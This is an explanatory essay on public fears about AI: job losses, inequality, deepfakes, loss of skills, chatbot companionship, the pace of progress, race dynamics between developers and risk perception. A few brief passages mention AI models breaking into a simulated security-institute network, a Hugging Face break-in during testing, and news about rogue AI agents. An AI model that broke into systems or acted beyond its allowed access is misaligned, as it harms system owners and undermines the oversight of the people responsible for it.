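The United States seems to have about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. This estimate comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

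The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs depends heavily on the trend line, which predicts 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million. If growth after 2019 would have been a quarter of a percentage point slower each year even without AI, the shortfall would be nearly 600,000 jobs smaller. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

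Age is a better clue to AI's part in this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the payroll records of several million US workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, which economists call exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the less exposed ones had grown by about 10%. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore this far below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

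$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

About half of that gap comes from growth in other jobs, so the gap doesn't mean one in five young office workers lost a job. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. It was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks, a pattern that neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce.

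Young workers often suffer first when employers cut back for any reason. Using public data, Meng and Chen (2026) found in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that by the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and to other industries. The same industries saw similar relative falls before generative AI existed, of about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession.

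This makes AI a less likely cause of the recent drop but doesn't rule it out. The drop was larger than those Meng and Chen found in most periods without a downturn. In the earlier recessions, older workers in these industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment held up. Meng and Chen conclude that their data can't show whether AI caused the drop.

Unemployment figures seem more reassuring. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. But the survey behind these figures classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison would miss graduates who have never had a job, the people whom employers have stopped hiring.

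### Two studies of the same country

To separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the economy, researchers need to know which employers use it. The strongest evidence that AI has had no effect comes from Denmark, which has unusually good records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar non-users.

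The average difference was close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect bigger than 2%. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If chatbots had replaced these workers, the fall should have been larger where people used them most.

However, the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were common at work. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms for almost another year, comparing each firm's employment with a trend estimated from 2021 and 2022. Relative to trend, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 6% lower than at non-users after two years, and 11% lower by late 2025. The difference came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, while employment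 at larger firms stayed on trend.

The extra year explains only part of the disagreement, because Bonin and colleagues already saw a gap after two years. They also studied firms that used any kind of AI, rather than workplaces that encouraged chatbots. And firms choose whether to adopt AI. A manager who has already decided to keep the company small may buy AI software to help do so, in which case AI didn't prompt the decision.

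Even if AI caused the whole 11%, few Danes may have lost work as a result. The central bank found no clear evidence of an effect on total employment. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, said this suggested that people who might have joined these firms had found jobs elsewhere. On the evidence so far, AI has most likely made some office jobs harder for young people to get without reducing the number of people in work by much.

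### What economists expect by 2050

Most of the people Pew polled were probably thinking of larger losses than these. To find out what specialists expect, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked what people expected overall, and what they would expect if AI progressed so rapidly that it surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts for the United States were:

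| Measure | Recent figure | Expected in 2050 | In 2050 with rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

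The 6% unemployment rate understates the change because it leaves out everyone who has stopped looking for work. The labor force participation rate, in the first row, reflects their exit and falls much more, from 62.6% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages.

The economists were far from sure of these middle estimates. If progress is rapid, the typical economist's 80% range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Within that range, AI could change working life very little, or more than anything has since women entered paid work in large numbers.

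Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts disagree about the economy mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it. The two groups gave nearly the same chance, 61% and 62%, to at least moderate AI progress by 2030. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the wide range of published growth forecasts to disagreement about how fast AI will improve, noting that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

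A forecast of the share of adults in the labour force combines both kinds of belief. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, and *R* and *S* are the shares expected with and without it, the overall forecast is

$$pR + (1-p)S$$

Karger and colleagues found that disagreements about the long run came mostly from different views of the effects of rapid progress, rather than of its likelihood. Suppose two economists both expect 55% with rapid progress and 60% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their forecasts are 59.5% and 57.5%, two points apart. Now suppose both still expect 60% without rapid progress and give it a 30% chance, but one expects 59% with it and the other 45%. Their forecasts are then 59.7% and 55.5%, more than four points apart.

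Economists who expected AI to have small effects wrote that earlier inventions such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that tasks AI couldn't do would slow production because people would still have to do them, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Those who expected the fastest growth tended to think AI would bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to overcome these obstacles.

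The scenarios stop at 2030, which is an important limit on the finding. Two economists may agree about 2030 but differ about 2050 because only one expects AI to keep improving. Karger and colleagues' method would count their difference as a disagreement about the economy.

### Whether new work will replace the old

People have feared mass unemployment from machines before, and new jobs appeared each time. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) found that about 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. Hardly anyone in 1940 could have named those jobs, so our inability to name the jobs of 2060 is no evidence that there won't be any.

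AI has already created some new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found that at workplaces that promoted chatbots, 17% of users had taken on new work because of them, compared with 8% at workplaces that didn't. McKinsey, a consultancy, expects the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management.

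The usual reply is that AI may also do the new work. Earlier machines were good at particular tasks, so when a loom took over weaving, people could learn other work long before anyone built a machine for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute continued employment in past waves of technology to this general ability to learn. AI developers are trying to build the same ability into software. If AI can learn a new task as fast and as cheaply as a person, inventing new tasks won't help workers much. A better model might take over many of the new tasks that Humlum and Vestergaard found, such as drafting text and checking AI's output.

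The bookkeeping example shows why steady employment today doesn't prove that jobs will last. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 2 and AI gradually takes over the ten tasks. When people still do four of them, employment is 2.5 times its original level. When they do only one, it would be ten times its original level, if the elasticity stayed the same. Employment falls to zero once AI does all ten. An occupation could therefore grow for years, and its members could reasonably feel safe, until AI learned the last task.

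Economists point out that, under the principle of comparative advantage, people can still do useful work when AI is better at everything, as long as there aren't enough computers to do it all. A top lawyer who types faster than any assistant still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour lost from legal work. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the work left for people will pay enough to live on. If AI can do an hour of a clerk's work for 50 cents, employers have no reason to pay a clerk much more than that for the same work.

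Some people will pay more to have a human do a job. Parents may want a person to look after their children even if a robot could do it more safely, and few people would watch robots play football. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect care and service jobs to make up 57% of the labour force by 2050 if progress is rapid, up from 46% at the start of 2025. Their forecast depends on employers still hiring people for this work when robots can help in any home, which nobody has been able to test yet.

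### Inequality without unemployment

Even if everyone keeps a job, AI could make a country much more unequal. In Karger and colleagues' forecasts, rapid progress makes the typical household richer and the gap wider at the same time. Rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Using the forecasts of workers' share, the total going to workers would be higher by

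$$\frac{0.45 \times 54.7}{0.50 \times 43.7} - 1 \approx 13\%$$

The rest, most of which goes to owners of companies and property, would be 38% higher. The median household's income would be only about 7% higher. This calculation is rough because it combines the middle answers to separate questions, but it shows how most people could gain from AI and still fall behind. The richest tenth of US households last held 80% of the nation's wealth in 1939.

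Whether that is bad depends partly on why inequality matters. If it matters only because some people are poor, a household on $100,000 has little reason to object. But wealth also buys influence over laws and news, and some goods stay scarce however rich a country becomes. If the richest households bid up the price of homes near good schools, a family with 7% more income may be less able to afford one.

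Even if the total number of jobs holds steady, many low-paid workers could lose theirs and lack the qualifications for the new ones. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, sales and transport, while about 60% of the growth is in the two highest-paid fifths. Only about one in seven of those 11 million workers could change occupations with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential.

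Economists and the public disagree about what to do. Among the economists, 72% supported retraining, but only 14% supported a government-guaranteed job for any adult who wants one. Of the public, 57% supported the job guarantee and 48% a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult. In the survey, the basic income came with a 15% tax on all goods and services and the job guarantee with a tax of 0.5%, so many people may have preferred the job guarantee because it was cheaper, rather than because they want work for its own sake and not just the money.

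### Not knowing what is real

The loss of shared trust is the social fear closest to misuse, since criminals and propagandists make many of the AI-generated fakes that erode it. But fakes also lead people to stop believing things that are true, a harm their makers may not intend.

Suppose one video in ten is fake, and a viewer judges both fake and genuine videos correctly 70% of the time. Out of 100 videos, the viewer will reject 7 of the 10 fakes but also 27 of the 90 genuine ones, so about four in five of the rejected videos are real. A more suspicious viewer will catch more fakes but also reject more genuine videos.

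Dishonest people can take advantage of this. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals and then showed them different possible responses from the politician involved. Politicians kept more support by falsely calling the story misinformation than by apologising or saying nothing. The false claim worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had watched it on video. It didn't reduce general trust in the media.

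The reassuring result for video may no longer hold, because Schiff and colleagues collected their data before convincing AI video was cheap to make. People may have believed the recordings because they thought recordings were hard to fake. A new experiment could test whether people now treat video more like text. If so, they will have to judge a recording by who published it, as they have always done with written reports. Readers can still trust a large newspaper whose name they know, but they will have no reason to trust an unknown bystander with a genuine film of police brutality.

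### Losing skills through reliance on AI

People who let AI do a task may become worse at it, or never learn it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested the second possibility with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only notes and textbooks. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam they then took without it.

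Students whose chatbot gave hints did even better during practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam. The harm therefore came from getting answers without working for them, and giving hints instead largely prevented it. But students choose their own tools at home, and many will prefer a chatbot that does their homework for them.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too, though the evidence is weaker. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of the patients they examined before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. They may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths.

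Relying on AI is dangerous when the AI may fail, or when people need the skill it replaces to notice its mistakes. A doctor who can no longer find growths unaided, for example, can't tell when the software has missed one. Not every lost skill matters this much, and hardly anyone minds that few people can still saddle a horse.

Junior lawyers and programmers have traditionally learned by doing simple work that AI can now do. A firm that stops hiring them saves money immediately and can recruit experienced people from its rivals for years. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit. No single firm can solve the problem cheaply, because the juniors it trains may leave for a competitor.

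### Chatbots in place of human company

Young Americans worry about AI's effect on relationships as well as on work. McClain and Park note that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to find. A chatbot is available at any hour, never gets bored and needs no favours in return, so a lonely person may find it easier company than a neighbour.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. For a housebound person who would otherwise talk to no one, this seems to do little harm. But feeling better after a conversation doesn't show what happens to a person's friendships over several years.

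In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether people used text or voice and whether the conversations were personal, but didn't control how much anyone used the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The chatbot may have isolated them, but they may well have used it more because they were already lonely. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the results don't show how they would have felt without one.

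A longer trial that gave only half of its participants a chatbot would be better evidence, but it could still miss harm to people outside it. If Ruth spends her evenings talking to a chatbot instead of phoning her sister, she may be content and would count as a success in a survey of chatbot users, even though her sister, who has never used one, has lost a weekly call.

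## Why speed itself is feared

Most of the harms described so far would be easier to deal with if they came slowly. A clerk with ten years' warning can retrain, and a hospital can replace its old software before AI agents learn to break into it. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a global catastrophe this century would be about five times as likely if progress is rapid, though AI also becomes more powerful in their rapid scenario. Speed could be a danger in itself, or it could just make the other dangers worse.

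### Whether speed adds harm or only hurries it

Suppose AI is going to gain twelve dangerous abilities, such as cloning voices or finding software flaws, and people need two years to protect themselves against each one. If one ability arrives each year, people face about two unsolved problems at a time. If all twelve arrive at once, they face twelve. But each ability goes unprotected for two years either way, so the total exposure is the same:

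$$12 \times 2 = 24 \text{ ability-years}$$

If harm simply adds up, faster progress brings it sooner without increasing it.

Speed increases the harm if twelve problems take longer to solve when they arrive at once than when they arrive one after another. This seems likely because there are only so many regulators and security engineers. Dangers can also combine, as when a scammer has both a cloned voice and the victim's stolen bank records. People can apply what they learn from one problem to the next only if there is some time between them.

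Speed can also do harm even if none of the other dangers occur. Suppose Ruth begins a four-year degree in translation, and by the time she graduates employers want something else. Degrees, mortgages and pensions all depend on guesses about the distant future, and fast change makes those guesses less accurate even if every change is an improvement.

Most people who complain about the pace seem to be worried about the other dangers. An AI researcher quoted by Common Dreams mentioned "a number of ways AI could go poorly" and thought humanity would need luck at the current "frankly terrifying pace".

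### What the polls on pace asked

In early May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked Americans, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" The choices were too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. YouGov (2026) describes a similar question asked three weeks later. Pew's February question, which Gottfried and colleagues report, also let people say they weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September AP-NORC poll that asked about AI development in the United States. The last column below includes only people who chose one of the three speeds.

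| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose a speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

These polls don't show that more people came to think AI was moving too fast during 2026. YouGov's 71% is higher than Pew's 63%, but the difference disappears once we leave out the people who were unsure. AP-NORC's figure is the lowest in the last column, even though its interviews followed weeks of news about rogue AI agents.

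The share may have grown since 2023, when 49% of respondents to a survey described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60% said it was too fast. That survey had different respondents and wording, so the growth is likely but not certain.

Democrats are more concerned about the pace than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies. YouGov (2026) found a nine-point gap in early May (77% and 68%), and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September (76% and 54%). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that President Trump had opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China. Some Republicans may have followed his lead. The polls found different patterns by age. In May, people over 65 were the most likely to say AI was moving too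 fast, but AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older.

People can think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to kill everyone. In YouGov's second poll, only 22% agreed that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, so at least two-thirds of those who said AI was moving "too quickly" didn't agree with that statement.

People also may not distinguish between how fast companies develop AI and how fast others adopt it. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January about the *use* of AI, six in ten said it was moving too quickly, close to the figures for its development.

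### Slowing down or stopping

Many people who think AI is moving too fast don't want to stop it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll that gave four options for what US companies should do, 47% of respondents chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

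Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% favoured a pause in a survey from the summer of 2025. That is roughly the share who would accept a stop, so it is compatible with only 30% preferring one. Verasight asked only whether people supported or opposed a pause, so someone who would rather slow down than stop could still support it if the alternative was to do nothing. Describing the pause as temporary and as the proposal of "some experts" probably also raised support.

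Researchers appear much less worried about speed than the public, perhaps partly because the two groups were asked different questions. Pollsters asked the public about pace directly, while researchers in the UCL survey of 2024 could name only their main worry. Just 1.6% named speed, but a researcher who thinks speed makes cyberattacks more dangerous would probably write "cyberattacks". More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI when asked directly.

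### How fast AI has improved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a test of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Within 14 months, a test that AI could barely do had become nearly useless for comparing models. The scores don't show that AI became twenty times better at mathematics, because a percentage depends on how hard the chosen problems are.

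AI can also progress faster than specialists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel in November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

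That 33% was only five problems out of fifteen. If we treat the fifteen as a random sample of such problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so the advance was smaller than the jump from one to five suggests. Still, FRI had found the same kind of underestimate on three other tests. The public also seems to have underestimated AI progress. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

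### Rules that arrive too late

Governments usually take years to write rules. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months to write, then by the time the rule takes effect the ability will have grown by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

Suppose a government spends two years writing a rule for AI agents that can work alone for one hour. If that time doubles every year, agents will be able to work alone for four hours when the rule takes effect. If it doubles every four months, they will be able to work alone for 64 hours, and a rule that assumed a person would check the results every hour may be useless. At the faster rate, the government would have to finish the rule within eight months to put it into effect before agents pass four hours.

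This problem mainly affects rules that mention a particular ability. A law against fraud covers cloned voices as well as forged letters, and it doesn't need rewriting when the cloning improves. A requirement to test every new model before release would also still apply as models improved, though the tests would need constant updating.

In some fields, slow institutions protect people because a product needs approval before anyone can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that medical AI that matches doctors' accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. Chatbots mostly reach the public without prior approval, so slow regulation leaves people unprotected and tends to favour the developer.

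Writing rules early also has drawbacks, since a government that misjudges the risks in 2026 may still be enforcing a rule in 2028 about a danger that never appeared. The report warns that policies designed for rapid deployment may be premature, while those that assume slow adoption may not manage the risks.

### Why competitors may go faster than they want to

Suppose two AI developers are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and a developer that races always beats one that is careful. If a racing developer wins, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what each can expect on average, with the first developer's result given first:

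| | Second developer is careful | Second developer races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| First developer races | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

Whatever the second developer does, the first does better by racing. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the second is careful, and 35 instead of 0 if the second races. The same is true for the second, so both race and get 35, though each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the usual argument for racing, but argues that proponents of racing overestimate the rewards and ignore how one side's racing pushes the other to race.

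The table treats a disaster as no worse than losing. Suppose instead that it costs each developer an extra 100. Everyone's result then falls by 30 whenever either developer races:

| | Second developer is careful | Second developer races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer is careful | 50, 50 | −30, 40 |
| First developer races | 40, −30 | 5, 5 |

Now a developer does best by being careful if its rival is careful (50 instead of 40), but still does best by racing if its rival races (5 instead of −30). Making the disaster worse never changes the second comparison, because a careful developer suffers just as much from a disaster its rival causes.

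This helps explain why people who model AI races reach different conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because coming second is so bad for them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the second table, either outcome can last, depending on what each developer expects the other to do. Convincing both developers that a disaster would be terrible isn't enough, because each also needs a way to check that the other has slowed down.

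Fortune reports that leaders of some of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company might do this while continuing to race because, as the tables suggest, it would lose by slowing down alone but gain from a rule that slowed everyone. It might also want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the call doesn't prove that its leaders are frightened.

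### How much safety a leader can afford

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes that choice. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the model, in which each developer has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the winner's *s* is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

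Suppose there are two developers, each knows the other's capability, and the loser gets nothing. If the leader chooses more safety than its lead allows, the other developer can win by choosing a little less. So the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, and if its lead is no more than 1, the chance of disaster is

$$1 - (c_1 - c_2)$$

The chance of disaster is 50% with a lead of 0.5 and 70% with a lead of 0.3. If the two competitors are level, disaster is certain.

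These percentages are not literal estimates, because the model measures capability and safety in the same invented units. It also assumes that safety only holds a developer back. Customers want AI that does what they ask and doesn't delete their files, so a developer can gain sales by being careful about those things. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. The model is most useful for showing that a close race can be more dangerous than a one-sided one, even if the developers are no more reckless by nature.

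### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could become faster still if AI does more of the work of improving AI. Whether it keeps getting faster depends on how much each improvement helps and how much harder the next one is. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as capable, research goes *r* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *h* times as much work. The next doubling then takes this multiple of the time the last one took:

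$$\frac{h}{r}$$

Suppose one doubling takes 12 months, and AI then makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much work, it will take 9.6 months. If it needs twice as much work, it will take 16 months, and progress will slow down even though AI is helping.

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up also matter. If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast:

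$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

AI can clearly do some of this work. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release, and GPT-5.2's score on the programming test came years ahead of forecasts. The experiments that OpenAI's newest models ran while breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network also resemble AI researchers' daily work, although a successful break-in is easier to recognise than a good research idea. None of these results measures how much sooner the next model will arrive.

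Computing power may be the hardest part to speed up, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. In FRI's survey, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. Better chips will get more computing out of each gigawatt, but a company with far more good ideas than it can test will still have to wait for computing power.

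The experts don't seem to have expected AI to replace most AI researchers soon. Their median forecast was that top AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, up about 40% from $14.2 million. A company whose software did nearly all its research could presumably manage with far fewer people. But the same experts underestimated progress in programming, so their forecast isn't very reassuring to someone who fears a sudden acceleration.

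### Fast invention and slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against fearing the pace of AI progress. They accept that AI can improve quickly in the laboratory, but expect it to change society slowly, as electricity did, because people and organisations take years to change how they work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the obstacles this view emphasises: regulatory approval, legal liability, reorganising workplaces and building infrastructure. Better models don't remove these obstacles, so on this view people will have much more time to adapt than AI's test scores suggest.

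The evidence on adoption partly supports them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew's question had changed slightly. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years, while the internet took about five years to become as widely used. Anthropic sells AI, but Pew's figure is similar, with 38% of employed adults using chatbots at work.

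These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, and only 24% of adults used a chatbot daily. Using a chatbot is also much easier than reorganising a company around one. Electricity similarly reached many buildings before factories were redesigned to make full use of it. Among US firms, *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found slow but steady uptake, concentrated in a small minority of businesses. People have taken up AI unusually fast, while organisations have been closer to the slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

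Some researchers expect the obstacles to give way suddenly. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that AI agents will improve much faster once they work in settings where software can reliably check their results. It says that steady improvement with no such turning point would count against this prediction. We therefore can't tell from a company's slow adoption in 2025 what will happen when agents can do a whole job and help install themselves.

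Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. It should give bookkeepers more time, because thousands of firms have to change before most bookkeepers lose their jobs. It does little to stop criminals, who need only one capable model and no approval, and AI-assisted cyberattacks are already rising. It does nothing to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because they happen before any customer adopts the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect gradual job losses, but a weak reason to ignore how fast AI is becoming more capable.

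### What slowing down would cost

A slower pace would also delay the benefits. Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, and that a one-year pause would delay this by a year. Suppose too that the pause would make it less likely that AI kills all eight billion people. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it reduced that chance by more than

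$$\frac{100{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{80{,}000}$$

Someone who expects far more from AI would need a larger reduction in risk to justify the pause. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could prevent half of those deaths, the pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by nearly 0.4 percentage points. A person who thinks the danger is tiny, or that a pause would not reduce it, could reasonably consider the delay a terrible mistake.

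Most Americans say they would accept some delay in AI development. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. Some people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a specific benefit they would have to wait for, such as a cancer drug.

Slowing down could also let rivals catch up. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten US voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 33% of respondents weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI.

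In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the effect of slowing down depends on who does it. If the leader is 0.5 ahead in capability and gives up 0.2, its lead shrinks to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%. If the developer in second place gives up 0.2 instead, the chance falls to 30%. If both slow down equally, the lead doesn't change and the model predicts no benefit.

That last result holds only because the model leaves out what people could do with the extra time. A year's delay would be valuable if governments used it to write rules and engineers used it to fix vulnerable software. Otherwise, the twelve dangerous abilities would arrive a year later, and people would still need two years to protect themselves against each one.

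## Psychological, media and historical explanations

Many people who fear AI have never heard of reward-seeking models or the prisoner's dilemma, so the arguments about its dangers can't fully explain their fear. Researchers have looked for other causes in how people judge risks, what they read and watch, and how societies reacted to earlier inventions.

### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why the public and experts disagree about what is dangerous. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. X-rays came 22nd on the League's list and seventh on the experts'. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of people each one kills in a year.

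To find out what the public's rankings depended on, Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were. A factor analysis grouped these qualities into two main scales. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems deadly, potentially catastrophic, hard to control and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on the *unknown* scale if it is new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

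AI wasn't one of those hazards, but surveys have since covered several components of both scales. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports on a September *Politico* poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The title overstates this result, since a person can see such a chance without being terrified. In a British survey for *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal found that people felt they had no control over how AI developed. Both results suggest that AI would score high on dread.

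AI probably scores high on the unknown scale too. When Rutgers researchers asked Americans whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, slightly worse than random guessing unless people could answer "don't know". Even developers can't fully explain their models' answers, so some of what the public finds mysterious about AI is poorly understood by experts too.

Slovic's work also helps explain why a harmless accident can cause great alarm. A train crash that kills many people may change little because people understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system seems like a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody but severely damaged the American nuclear industry. People may have taken the Hugging Face break-in, which also injured nobody, as the same kind of sign.

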